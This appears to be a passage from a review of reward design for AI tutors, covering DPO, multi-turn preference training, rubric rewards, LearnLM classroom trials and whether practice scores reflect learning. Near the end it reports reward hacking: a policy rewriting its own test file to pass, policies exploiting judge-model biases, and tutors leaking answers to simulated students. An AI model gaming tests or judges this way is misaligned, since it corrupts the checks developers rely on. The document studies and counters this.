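Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own replies, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the starting model is penalised. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that scores 1.2 but has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which leaves 0.97. The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of reply that raters compared. Elsewhere, a high score may be the reward model's error, and training the policy to seek such scores leads to over-optimisation.

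Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

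Both replies answer the same $x$, so the $Z$ term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

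To express the 69% preference at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. If each reply has 100 tokens, the policy can do this by raising the probability of each token in the preferred reply by only about 4% and lowering the probability of each token in the rejected reply by about the same amount.

DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning and is simpler to run. In its basic form, however, it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, even as the policy's replies change during training.

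### Comparing whole conversations

Suppose a user asks a vague question, and one reply answers it straight away while another asks for more detail. A rater who sees only these two replies can't tell which is better, because that depends on what the user says next and how the system uses the answer. Shani and colleagues at Google make this argument in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, and also give the example of a seller whose opening price looks absurd alone but works as part of a bargaining strategy. They instead generate two complete conversations from the same starting point and ask which went better.

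"Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback" describes two ways to train a policy on a judge's choices between conversations. In multi-turn RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a Bradley–Terry reward model scores the finished conversation, and a second network estimates from each turn how the rest is likely to go, so the policy can learn which turns helped. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) uses no scores. Instead, a preference model predicts which of two conversations the judge would choose, and the policy competes against its own current version. Ignoring the drift penalty, the aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which exists even when preferences are circular. The penalty also extends easily to conversations. Because the trained and reference policies face the same user, the total drift is the expected sum of the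 drift at each of the policy's turns.

In the simulated teaching task, multi-turn RLHF won 55% of comparisons against its single-reply equivalent with a 770-million-parameter model, and 82% with a 3-billion-parameter model. It also beat a baseline that played out both candidate replies to the end of the conversation before comparing them. Shani and colleagues suspect that such estimates become outdated as the policy changes. The results support comparing whole conversations, but they don't show that human comparisons would work as well, because language models played the student and made the judgements.

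A second experiment compared tests and preferences more directly. A simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, which a program could use as the reward. The dealer averaged 58.4 when trained on the price, and 58.6 when trained with MTPO using only a preference model learned from comparisons of conversations. Discarding the exact prices made very little difference, although the comparisons were derived from those prices and so were unusually reliable.

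Later work also adapted DPO to conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), which is for agents that act over several steps. It also describes multi-turn versions of DPO and of KTO, a related method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each output. Two conversations soon diverge, so their later turns no longer share the same $x$ and the $Z$ terms in DPO don't cancel. DMPO changes the drift constraint so that they cancel.

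Comparing whole conversations, unlike comparing single replies, requires someone to play the user in every new conversation. During training, that is normally a simulator. In tutoring, the human judges have often been replaced too. Adak and colleagues describe tutors trained on synthetic preferences or on a student model's predicted answers.

### How experts supervise a tutor

*LearnLM* describes training conversations that each open with an instruction a teacher or developer might give, such as to use a motivating tone or not to reveal the answer. Human raters label LearnLM's replies by how well they follow the instruction. Google chose this approach after deciding that ideal tutoring was "prohibitively difficult to define" across ages, subjects and cultures. Raters therefore only have to agree on whether the model did what the teacher asked, not on what good teaching is. The team found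 reinforcement learning from these labels much more effective than imitating example conversations, because the labels captured subtle differences in how the model interpreted its instructions.

To evaluate LearnLM, experts with at least two years' experience as tutors produced 2,360 conversations based on 49 scenarios. They also completed 10,192 assessments, answering 31 questions about each conversation they reviewed. On average, the reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31% of the scale and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from, by 13%. But the experts who had played the learners had no substantial preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and one called LearnLM "a bit patronizing".

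*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, 2025) found the same split five months later. The 189 educators who played learners ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their goals, but the 206 experts who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o that "as a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but called it "not good at all" from a tutor's point of view. A developer who trains on preferences must therefore decide whose preferences to use, and either group's preferences may not track learning.

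Experts also disagree with one another. In Google's first LearnLM report, about 60 experts judged individual turns on nine qualities, such as whether the tutor promoted engagement. *SPHERE* (2025), an outside review of evaluation methods, describes their agreement as low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Petukhova and Kochmar had four annotators choose between two replies at a time, and agreement was higher, at 0.72 on a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa. It was perfect for pairs that the checklist had scored far apart and 0.62 for pairs with close scores. Comparing two replies may be easier than rating one, but these annotators may also have shared more assumptions, since they were graduates in computer science or language processing rather than teachers.

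Annotators agree less on longer material. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a collection of test cases for harmful tutoring, annotators' kappa was on average 0.05 lower for conversations than for single exchanges, probably because they had to decide when the harm began. The simulated experiments don't show this drawback of judging whole conversations.

However, some disagreement among raters reflects the nature of teaching, and more careful raters would not remove it. In *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach* (2025), ten experts assessed a tool that explains spelling errors and chooses what to do about them. All ten gave the same rating to 74.7% of its explanations but to only 26.7% of its actions. Agreement on the explanations was easier because their ratings were close to the maximum, but the actions also scored well. Experts can agree on why a student made an error and still prefer different next steps,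 several of which may be good.

Petukhova and Kochmar then built a reward model for replies to mathematical mistakes. They trained it on 2,979 pairs ranked by the checklist, plus pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4 had improved one aspect of a reply, and kept the human comparisons for testing. The best version, with half a billion parameters, matched the human choice on 74% of 414 pairs. Two general-purpose reward models sixteen times its size scored 64% and 68%, and language models prompted to choose the better reply scored 58% to 66% on a slightly smaller set. A modest amount of specialised data therefore helps a great deal, but the 74% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same 414 pairs to pick the best of several training mixtures.

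Google's arena report lists expense as a limitation. The tutor's side of a LearnLM conversation alone averages about 1,900 words. If reading a conversation and answering the 31 questions takes 15 minutes, the 10,192 assessments took about 2,550 hours. At £35.29 an hour, the average rate for an online tutor in Britain, comparing the four systems once would cost about £90,000, excluding the cost of producing the conversations. By contrast, the tutoring run, with 16,000 automatically scored conversations, cost $400.

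### LearnLM in five schools

The best real-world evidence for human preference supervision comes from a classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025). Eedi runs a mathematics platform that many British secondary schools use in lessons. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of them received a written hint aimed at their misconception, and the other 74 entered a text chat. For each chat, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM.

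In the supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message and a tutor approved, edited or replaced it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, worked in both kinds of session. They left 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
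| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The last row matters most because it measures success on a new topic without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The trial's analysis gives a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, which is encouraging, but there may be no difference. The evidence for LearnLM's advantage over written hints is much stronger. Students who had needed no help on the previous unit succeeded 69.0% of the time, so the LearnLM group had nearly caught up with them. The trial counted only next units that students attempted on the same day, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasted.

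LearnLM had barely raised the simulated student's solve rate in the tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, so its success with real students is a reason to be cautious about rankings from simulation. The tutors' edits also support the argument about timing and tact. Pacing was the most common reason for changing a draft, at 44.3% of edits. LearnLM would keep asking a student to explain an answer that the student already understood, and one tutor recalled that "the students just got frustrated". Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone. But LearnLM still had these faults after training on human judgements, and a person who could see the student's reactions had to correct them.

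The trial tested a whole supervised system rather than the choice of reward. LearnLM was trained on example conversations as well as preferences, and the platform gave it the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It was instructed to ask guiding questions, and a qualified teacher checked every message. Any of these could account for the results. To isolate the effect of the reward, a trial would have to give two groups of students versions of the same starting model that differed only in their training, with the same instructions and supervisors.

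## The case for combining the two

Many researchers think developers can combine outcome tests with human preference. People would write the criteria for a good conversation and check samples of the scoring, while machines would apply the criteria to every rollout.

The costs favour this division of labour. In an experiment from *Autorubric* (2026), experts prepared about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts, or roughly 3,000 in total, before training began. A judge model then applied them during 50 steps of training, giving about 95,000 verdicts (calculated from the stated batch sizes) for around $12.

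The two kinds of reward can also cover different tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. The mixture worked better than either reward alone.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic method. One of its training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric gives separate credit for applying the formula, recommending the smaller dose and explaining the reason for it, so a partly correct response still earns some reward.

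A judge model reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which a response meets by avoiding a mistake, get 0.9. A verifiable reward is a special case of this scheme, with a single criterion that a program can check.

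Suppose a student adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7, and a tutor holds four conversations about the mistake. In conversation C, it wrongly agrees that 1/3 equals 3/12, then praises the student for reaching 6/12, although the correct answer is 7/12.

| | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the tutor states is correct | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The tutor identifies the mistake | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
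| The student finds the common denominator | 0.7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| The tutor doesn't give away the answer | 0.9 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The tutor is encouraging | 0.3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Reward from adding** | | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.52 | −0.80 | +0.27 | −0.98 |
| **Reward if correctness is a condition** | | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.53 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.27 | +0.17 | −1.53 | +0.08 |

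When the scores are simply added, training reinforces C, because its good teaching manner outweighs its false mathematics. Making correctness a condition for any reward fixes this, but it also lowers the group average, so training slightly reinforces B, in which the tutor gives away the answer. Adding a condition that the tutor not give away the answer would change B's advantage to −0.93. But each extra condition leaves more conversations with no reward, and so more groups with no differences in reward to compare.

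*V-Rubrics* (2026) applies a similar veto to questions about images. A single confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for the other criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum, although it hides which criterion raised or lowered the reward. They compared several sources of criteria on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians:

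| What the judge used to score responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics matched the physicians' only when the model was given a reference answer. Expert knowledge therefore still helped, but a good answer was enough to provide it. The evaluation also favours policies trained on rubrics, since HealthBench scores responses with rubrics. The experiments covered single answers in medicine and science, and Gunjal and colleagues leave dialogue to later work.

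### Revising the rubric as the policy improves

A criterion that every rollout meets has no effect on a GRPO update, so a fixed rubric becomes less informative as the policy improves. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only criteria that all the current outputs fully satisfy. A language model compares those outputs and writes a new criterion for a difference in quality that the rest of the rubric misses. The judge then rescores the same outputs before the policy update.

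On video scripts, revising the rubrics this way raised the average quality score from 71.98 with fixed rubrics to 75.80. Criteria that targeted flaws in the outputs worked better than criteria that described desirable qualities. Two other ways of revising rubrics did worse than keeping them fixed, possibly because they also discarded criteria that still separated good scripts from bad ones.

Sometimes the task is too easy for any rubric to help. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow written instructions. Revising the rubrics raised the model's average score only from 50.51 to 51.04. Adding a new requirement to a prompt whenever two of the model's responses were equally good raised it to 51.96. In tutoring, the equivalent of an added requirement would be a harder problem or a more confused student.

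An exhausted rubric can also push a model to add details that increase the risk of false statements. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which trains a medical consultation model partly on conversations with simulated patients, reports that the previous model had met most of the common criteria and was adding rarer clinical details to earn the last few points. The new training keeps the rubric but adds a separate checker that splits a response into individual claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each.

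Human preferences can also train the model that writes the rubric. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on emotional support, the model earns a higher reward when a judge using its rubric scores the reply people preferred above the one they rejected. The preferences then influence the criteria for conversations that nobody has rated.

### A Socratic tutor with eight rewards

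*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a rubric to whole tutoring conversations. It trains a Socratic tutor, which guides a student with questions instead of explaining the solution. The simulated student has a profile of five traits, such as perseverance and attention, and an explicit record of what it has mastered, which changes during the conversation.

After the conversation, a judge model reads it with the problem, a reference solution and the student's state. It scores accuracy, control of answer leakage, completeness, cognitive load (how manageable the explanations are), Socratic guidance, encouragement to reflect, adaptation to the student, and emotional support. An incomplete lesson scores zero on every criterion.

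For each dimension $k$, the training program averages the criteria and rounds the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that tiny differences between scores don't drive the training. It then reduces the rounded score $r_k$ for unnecessary length:

$$\tilde r_k = \ell_k + (r_k - \ell_k)\,0.98^{\,n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of turns beyond the shortest completed conversation in the group, and $\ell_k$ is the lowest score that would round to $r_k$. With five extra turns, a score of 0.9 falls to about 0.89. It cannot fall below 0.8, so a long lesson always scores higher than a shorter one in a lower band.

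The program calculates a separate GRPO-style advantage for each dimension and averages the eight. Averaging the scores first would let the dimensions that vary most dominate the update. Chang and colleagues compared the two methods using their own judge. When they averaged the scores first, reinforcement learning improved guidance and reflection but lowered the score for leakage control from 75.9 to 74.1. Separate advantages raised it to 84.7. Without the length penalty, lessons grew from about 7 rounds to more than 15.

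Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not provide the training reward, then scored the finished tutor. The tutor's average score rose from 69.1 before PEARL's training to 84.2 afterwards. Leakage control rose from 41.1 to 76.5, and encouragement to reflect from 37.0 to 82.6. GPT-5.1 scored 85.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 90.4. The evaluator is not fully independent of the training reward, because PEARL's judge was trained on 803,000 examples that Gemini 3 Pro labelled. The evaluator and the judge may therefore apply the same standards for good tutoring.

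Experienced teachers gave a more independent assessment by comparing complete conversations without knowing which tutor had produced them. Counting a tie as half a win, PEARL had a win rate of 66% against its starting model and 80% and 83% against two specialised tutoring systems, but only 43% against GPT-5.1 and 41% against Gemini 3 Flash.

Two of the teachers also checked the judge by independently comparing 300 pairs of conversations, then discussing any disagreements. PEARL's judge chose the same conversation as the teachers in 82.0% of pairs, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.1. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on the 82.0% is about four points, so PEARL's lead over GPT-5.1 is uncertain.

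Agreement was 94.3% when the two conversations differed greatly in quality and 69.3% when they were close. The lower figure may be more relevant to training, because training compares several attempts by the same tutor at the same problem. Even at that accuracy, the judge's assessments can still provide a useful training signal when averaged over many groups, provided its mistakes don't all favour the same behaviour.

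Chang and colleagues show that using a model to apply people's criteria can produce a tutor that teachers prefer. But their reward does not include a post-test, and all the tutor's students were simulated.

### Learning from what users write next

Users often show what was wrong with a reply by asking again. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of user messages repeated a request with some feedback, such as a correction or a call for more detail. Only 1.25% simply expressed approval.

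Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction turns users' follow-up messages into preference pairs. A language model rewrites the original reply using the user's next message, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite. The policy also receives a summary of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. For requests without a follow-up, the model writes 64 replies, and a reward model uses the summary to choose the best and worst.

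A judge model compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies. The starting model won 32.5% of comparisons, and the model trained on rewrites won 52.0%. But a version that rewrote the replies without using the users' feedback won 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for only about six points of the gain. Ten people also made 50 comparisons each and preferred the trained model to the starting one about 73% of the time.

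Real messages are a noisy guide because some contradict earlier requests and some ask for something harmful. When Jin and colleagues stopped using reward models to filter the pairs, the gain in user-based tests fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward model. The method adds the user's next message to the policy's context and measures how this changes the probability of each token in the original reply. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no" and complains after getting a full sentence. With the complaint in its context, the policy gives the extra words a lower probability, and training makes them less likely even before any complaint. Most of the gains were small. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9%.

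Both methods learn from the feedback of someone who needed the reply, which an outside rater can't provide. In tutoring, though, students might often reply "just tell me the answer", and training on that message would undo the effect of the leakage penalty.

### Rewarding correct answers that look human

Another hybrid uses examples of human work instead of written criteria. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish human outputs from the policy's. The reward is the result of the automatic check, 0 or 1, multiplied by the discriminator's estimate $D$ that a person produced the output. For a perfect discriminator that sees equal numbers of both,

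$$D(z) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(z)}{p_{\text{human}}(z) + p_{\text{policy}}(z)}$$

where $z$ is some feature of the output. In one experiment, more than half of the stories from a policy trained without the discriminator had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. If tone were the only feature, an ominous story would have a $D$ of about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story about 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. The policy would therefore earn more by varying its tone.

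The discriminator also reduced cheating. In an arithmetic task where the policy could rewrite its own test file, it cheated in more than 96% of its outputs after ordinary training with verifiable rewards. Adding the discriminator cut this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The examples for this task came from another language model, and a tenth of them also contained cheating.

This task also provides experimental evidence on whether to add or multiply the two scores. When Damani and colleagues added them, a cheating output still received the full point for passing the test, even after the discriminator had detected the cheating. Multiplying them brought the reward for such outputs close to zero and worked much better. In a bug-fixing task, where small, human-like edits did not conflict with passing the tests, the choice made little difference.

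None of these experiments trained a dialogue system. A tutoring version could multiply the solve rate by the probability that a human tutor wrote the tutor's lines, which would require many transcripts of good tutors. It would also require choosing the discriminator's features carefully. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. Short summaries of plot, style and tone worked better.

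### Where the human work remains

Each of these schemes reduces the number of conversations that people must rate, but people still provide much of what it needs.

| Scheme | Answers or tests | Criteria | Records of real people | People who checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated post-test | Problems with known answers | Instructions for the judges | None for a role-playing student | No real students |
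| Rubrics as Rewards | Reference answers | Physicians' rubrics in one version | None for the training method | Physicians' rubrics in the evaluation |
| PEARL | Reference solutions | Eight teaching dimensions | None for its simulated student | Teachers, including 300 pairs to check the judge |
| Human Interaction | None for ordinary chats | Instructions for classifying messages | Users' conversations | Ten participants |
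| Discriminator | Program tests or a judge's choice | A choice of features | Human bug fixes and stories | Model judges and program tests only |

A learned simulator would add transcripts of real users to this list. Writing rubrics can also take several rounds. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, a model drafted a rubric for each case, and physicians requested revisions until they approved it. They removed criteria that rewarded the original doctor's wording rather than sound care.

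Claims to train "without human annotation" need to be read with this list in mind. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses the phrase for a system that learns from customers' purchases, complaints and corrections. The phrase is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody was hired to label the conversations, but customers wrote the corrections and decided what to buy, so the system still learns from human judgement. A tutor that trains on simulated post-tests has a stronger claim, since no person judges its conversations. Even so, people wrote its problems and the judges' instructions, and only a trial with students can show whether they learn from it.

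### The judge's own biases

The main objection to combining the two is that a judge model has its own biases, which the policy will learn to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used. At regular intervals, they used three stronger models to check the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. On medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

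The judge often gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the response never made, or accepted an answer on roughly the right topic. A tutoring criterion such as "identifies the mistake and asks the student to correct it" would be prone to the first error, and splitting it into two criteria is an easy precaution.

Defenders of judge models can reply that developers can measure and reduce these errors. With a stronger judge, the share of new credits that were wrong didn't rise, staying between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine audit in which a stronger model from a different family regrades the policy's outputs every 20 steps. A growing difference between the two judges' scores is a warning of reward hacking, while a constant one may only mean that one judge is more generous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in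 automatic scoring, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, and an auditing program that had no information about the judge flagged all six runs.

A better judge, however, can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that models judging with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models judging without it preferred the original. The trained policy's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. An audit that uses the same rubric would miss these losses. People who check samples need to read some whole conversations without the rubric, then add any criteria it lacks.

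## Does passing the test mean the user was helped?

When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor without penalizing it for leaking answers, it learned to give its simulated student the solutions. A real student can also pass a test without learning what the developer wanted to teach.

### Four tests of learning

In a school experiment in Turkey, one problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The student has to know that parallel lines have the same slope, here 2/3, and find the line with that slope through the point. A developer could reward a tutor for the student's success on any of four tests.

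| Test | Example | How a student might pass without learning the idea from the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, straight after the conversation | The line through (−2, 3) again | Copy the tutor's answer |
| New problem, alone | The line through (1, 4) parallel to 3x − y + 2 = 0 | Repeat the steps with new numbers |
| Delayed test | A similar problem five weeks later | Learn it elsewhere in the meantime |
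| Transfer test | Two taxi firms charge £2 per kilometre plus different fixed fees. An 8-kilometre trip with one of them costs £21. What is its fixed fee? | Do the arithmetic without connecting it to parallel lines |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward a simulated student's success on the same problem the tutor helped with, while Macina and colleagues reward success on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. Neither reward includes a delay, but a delay would mean little for a simulated student anyway. A language model with fixed weights doesn't gradually forget a lesson over five weeks, because its access to the lesson depends only on whether the transcript is in its context.

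Two tutors can rank differently on an immediate test and a later one. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists "desirable difficulty" and "productive struggle" among effective teaching methods. Both rely on practice that the student finds hard, so a tutor that uses them may lower the student's score today but raise it next month.

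### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

The Turkish experiment shows how much the choice of test can matter. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students mathematics lessons with or without a chatbot (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025).

An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked on practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem used the same concept as one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

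The classes differed only in the help available during practice. Some had their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT, prompted to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. The rest had GPT Tutor, whose prompt included the solution, a list of common student mistakes supplied by teachers, and an instruction to give hints but never the full solution.

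| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and each score in the chatbot rows is the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but barely changed exam scores. The 95% interval for its effect on the exam runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.02, so its safeguards prevented most or all of the harm, but the improvement in practice produced no measurable gain in learning.

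If a developer had used the practice score as the reward, GPT Tutor would have come first, which does no harm. But GPT Base would have scored higher than the textbooks, so a developer choosing between those two would have picked the option that left students worse at mathematics.

GPT-4's mistakes also explain much of GPT Tutor's large lead over GPT Base on the practice problems. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time, so students who copied its answers also copied its errors. For a problem on which GPT-4 makes no errors, the estimated gains in practice are nearly the same, at 0.362 with GPT Base and 0.337 with GPT Tutor. The corresponding exam effects are −0.035 and +0.029, although neither is reliably different from zero. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did,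 so practice scores for a chatbot built today might not distinguish giving answers from teaching.

The effects of GPT-4's errors suggest that students were copying. Its arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students who were following the working should catch arithmetic errors more often. Its reasoning errors on a practice problem also had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problem, as one would expect if students hadn't absorbed the reasoning.

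The experiment compared prompts and used no reinforcement learning. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and a rule against revealing them, so the experiment can't show which of these protected the students. The exam came straight after practice, so it tested whether students could solve a new problem alone, but not whether they could still do so later.

One objection is that the exam is the wrong target because people will always have chatbots, as they have calculators. Bastani and colleagues answer that calculators are reliable and chatbots aren't, so users still need the skill to check the output. That answer was strong when the chatbot was wrong half the time, but it is weaker now. For schools, a better answer may be that later topics build on earlier ones, so a student who can't find a slope will struggle to follow a calculus lesson.

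Outside education, users often just want the task done, as when they call an airline to rebook a flight. Writing help falls in between, since one user needs a letter sent today and another wants to become a better writer. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) call current AI systems "fundamentally short-sighted collaborators" because developers optimise them for instant, complete responses, whereas a mentor also cares about the other person's growth. Checking the finished letter with a program doesn't show which kind of help the user needed.

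### A post-test at the end of a lesson

Real students can be tested on their own within a single lesson, as Kestin, Miller and colleagues did for *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025). Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* describes the experiment, which involved 194 students in the introductory Harvard physics course. The comparison was demanding because students in the ordinary class worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer, with explanations afterwards. The public broadcaster KQED reports that students using the AI tutor did the same activities, and that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for class. The tutor was also instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

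Two groups of students began with the same average knowledge. After the lesson, the average score was 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 in class, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). A developer could use a score like this as a reward, since the test is short and can be graded without anyone judging how well the tutor taught.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, by Pardos and Bhandari (2024), also measured learning directly. They randomly assigned 274 people, each studying one of four areas of mathematics, to hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. But the difference between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints were better. An experiment with about 90 people per group can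 miss differences in learning that matter.

A test at the end of a lesson doesn't measure what happens later. It can't show whether the physics students remembered the material at the end of term or could use it in an engineering course. It also can't detect a habit of relying on help, which may take many lessons to form. So even if Macina and colleagues had used real students, their tutor would still have abandoned the practice of gradually reducing help.

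### What tutoring studies measure

Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of tutors built on language models, published up to August 2026. They recorded what each study measured and the strongest claim it could support about learning.

| What the study measured | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching | 77 | 87.5% |
| Any later result for a learner or a task | 34 | 38.6% |
| Learning by real people | 10 | 11.4% |
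| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1.1% |

The second row makes the field look slightly better than it is, because it includes results from simulated students, such as the solve rate reported by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. But many of the 88 studies weren't designed to show that anyone learned. Some, for example, present a method for estimating what a student knows. It is fairer to count only the 34 studies that report some result, 10 of which measured human learning. The Harvard experiment is among the 10, but it doesn't count as evidence of transfer or retention.

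Of the 88 studies in the audit, 15 trained a tutor or optimised its policy, and only one of those, by Chung and colleagues, measured learning by real people. That study used reinforcement learning to choose the next problem, not to change the chatbot's dialogue. So no study in the audit both trained a tutor's dialogue and measured whether people learned from it. The audit isn't exhaustive, since it omits the Turkish experiment and the LearnLM trial in British schools.

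Only one study, a 2026 experiment in mathematics practice by Oreopoulos and colleagues, has a delayed measure. Adak and colleagues conclude from it that immediate success and lasting learning "need not move together". If that holds more widely, the tests most researchers use as rewards could favour the wrong tutors, and almost nobody has collected the data needed to check.

### When the check itself is wrong

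Automatic checks can also give the wrong mark, which is a separate problem from the doubt about what they measure. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* cites an audit by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that found faults in the tasks and rewards of τ-bench.

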